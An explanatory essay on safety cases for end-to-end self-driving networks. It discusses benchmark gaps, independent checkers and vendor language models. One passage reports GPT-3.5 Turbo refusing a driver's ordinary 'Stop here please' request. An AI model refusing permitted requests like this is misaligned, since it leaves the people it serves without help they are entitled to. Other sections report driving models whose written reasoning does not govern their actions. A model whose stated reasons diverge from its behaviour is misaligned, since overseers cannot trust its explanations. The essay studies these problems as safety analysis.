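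The choice of test matters too. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several driving models on real driving logs. One received no images, only the car's speed, its recent path and navigation instructions. In simulations where other traffic did not react to the car, it scored 92.5 over three seconds, while a model that had cameras and wrote out its reasoning scored 92.4. A model with no camera input would therefore meet a requirement based on this score. The test has to include enough scenes in which the car must respond to something it could not have predicted from its own motion, and engineers still need a hazard analysis to choose those scenes.

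### Predicted objects and written reasons

An end-to-end network can output more than driving commands. Tesla's can also predict objects, traffic lights and occupied space, or explain a decision in words. Elluswamy says this helps engineers debug the system and gives some guarantees about its safety. With such predictions, the town car's engineers could keep their 50-metre requirement and apply it to the predicted pedestrians.

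But the car may not use those predictions. Elluswamy also says that only the control actions matter in the car and that "everything else is auxiliary". Suppose one branch of a network reports pedestrians, while another controls the brakes and has learned to respond mainly to the brake lights of the car ahead. Both branches would usually look right in traffic, but on an empty road the network could report a child at 50 metres and fail to brake.

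Song and colleagues found that a driving model's planned path can be disconnected from its written reasoning. When they replaced the driving decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the model's planning score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. In another test, they flipped the car's recent path left to right. In every case they inspected, the model's reasoning was correct for the scene, for example supporting a left turn, but the planned path went in the opposite direction.

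*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and how its behaviour would change if the scene were different. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting the car's path (−0.1). This correlation is across models, so it cannot show whether any one model uses its own answers. A more direct test replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory explanations, and the path it predicted did not change. The paper reports this test on only one scene, as proof that this can happen and not as a measure of how often it does.

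NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) presents Alpamayo's reasoning as support for ISO/PAS 8800 safety arguments, and as a way to tell whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or the choice of action. The company reports that further training made the first Alpamayo's reasoning and actions 37% more consistent with each other. But if the network computes both from the same internal state, they can agree in thousands of ordinary scenes without the reasoning influencing the action.

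Before engineers rely on an intermediate output in a safety case, they should alter it and check that the car's action changes. If altering a pedestrian prediction does not change the braking, the prediction is still useful for debugging, but a requirement on it does not control the hazard.

### A checker needs perception too

Developers of end-to-end systems do not rely on the network alone. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that a company cannot just add data and hope hallucinations go away. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software warns that even the best models still hallucinate.

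One remedy is a separate checker that can overrule the network. In 2017, Salay and colleagues suggested a "safety envelope" that would restrict a learned component to behaviours known to be safe. Waymo has a validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end software with a second, safety-certified system that has its own perception and planning.

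The battery monitor described earlier could measure voltage and temperature directly, but a driving checker must locate people, so the engineers again need a detector and requirements for it.

Those requirements can be easier to meet in some ways. A checker for the town car only has to prevent a collision, so it can brake late and hard. If it skips the tracker's 0.4-second wait, it can reach full braking in 0.6 seconds. At 50 km/h and 7 m/s², the car then stops in 22 metres, so the checker doesn't need to detect people 50 metres away. It also doesn't need to identify an object, only to detect that something is in the way.

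Without the tracker, the checker acts on single images, and at 20 images a second it processes 72,000 an hour. To keep needless hard braking to at most once in 100 hours, it could have only one false detection in the car's path per 7.2 million images. SMIRK's limit of 0.1% per image would allow 72 false detections an hour.

The checker also needs assumptions about how people behave. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb, 1.1 metres from the side of the car's path. At walking pace, she could be in front of the car in 0.8 seconds. To guarantee that the car could always stop for her, the checker would have to limit it to about 9 km/h. To let the car drive at a normal speed, its designers must assume that people at the kerb usually stay there. They must also decide which signs that someone is about to step out should override that assumption, which is the same prediction problem that the checker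 was supposed to avoid.

Finally, the checker should not miss the same people as the network. Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, but the layer is also a learned system. The decoder that generates Waymo's trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and the company does not explain in its posts how much the layer relies on those signals. If it relies on them heavily, the plan and the check could both omit a pedestrian the encoder misses. NVIDIA's second system should share fewer errors with the first, but glare could still affect both if they use the same cameras.

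### A language model from another company

A carmaker can also buy a general-purpose model that someone else trained for other uses. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) assesses this practice against ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448. It separates "upstream" problems, which come from how the provider built the model, from "downstream" ones, which come from its use in a particular vehicle.

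The case study is Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. The study tested four models with the same 30 spoken requests. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move right, but the speech software passed on an empty message, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left.

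Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as agreement with human values and with what people intend the system to do. The specification covers alignment only briefly. It suggests reward modelling, which shapes a model's behaviour during training, but a carmaker usually can't retrain a closed model this way. It also suggests specifying the values, which in practice often means writing instructions to the model in plain language. Nobody has established that such instructions are reliable enough for a safety-critical system.

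"Aligned with human values" is also too vague to test. A requirement derived from the hazard can be tested: when the driver asks the car to stop, it shall begin a safe stop within a stated time, and shall fail to do so no more than once in 1,000 requests. Testers would need about 3,000 varied requests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit. Thirty requests can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, and Feakins and colleagues state that they were not estimating a failure rate.

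Latency, which they assess under ISO 21448, is easier to specify. Three of the models took 1.8 to 3.7 seconds on average from speech to command, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 25 to 51 metres. The fourth, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, once took 105 seconds, in which the car would travel almost 1.5 kilometres. They conclude that models that reason at length before answering are unsuitable for real-time control.

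That conclusion is too broad for models built for driving. NVIDIA reports that the first Alpamayo, which also writes out its reasoning, took 99 milliseconds in road tests. Waymo does consider vision-language models too slow for direct control. So its own vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, advises on unusual scenes while the faster encoder handles immediate dangers. The decoder then needs a rule, written or learned, for what to do before the advice arrives.

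The split of duties is harder to fix than the delay. In its description of Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA tells developers to test the model for their own use, both alone and in the whole system, and to make sure it meets their industry's requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for tracing such requirements back to the training data, but a carmaker cannot do this for a requirement about fog because NVIDIA keeps its 80,000 hours of training video private. The carmaker can only add its own fog images and test the result.

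The carmaker can't substitute the provider's test results for its own. Some of the results in the Alpamayo 1.5 description appear beside a leftover note to update the numbers for the 10-billion-parameter model, which is the model it describes, so they may be out of date. The published Alpamayo models are also not meant to run in a car. Carmakers use them to train smaller models, which may make different mistakes, so the carmaker has to derive requirements for the version that will run in the car and test that version. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with such models around late 2026 or early 2027.
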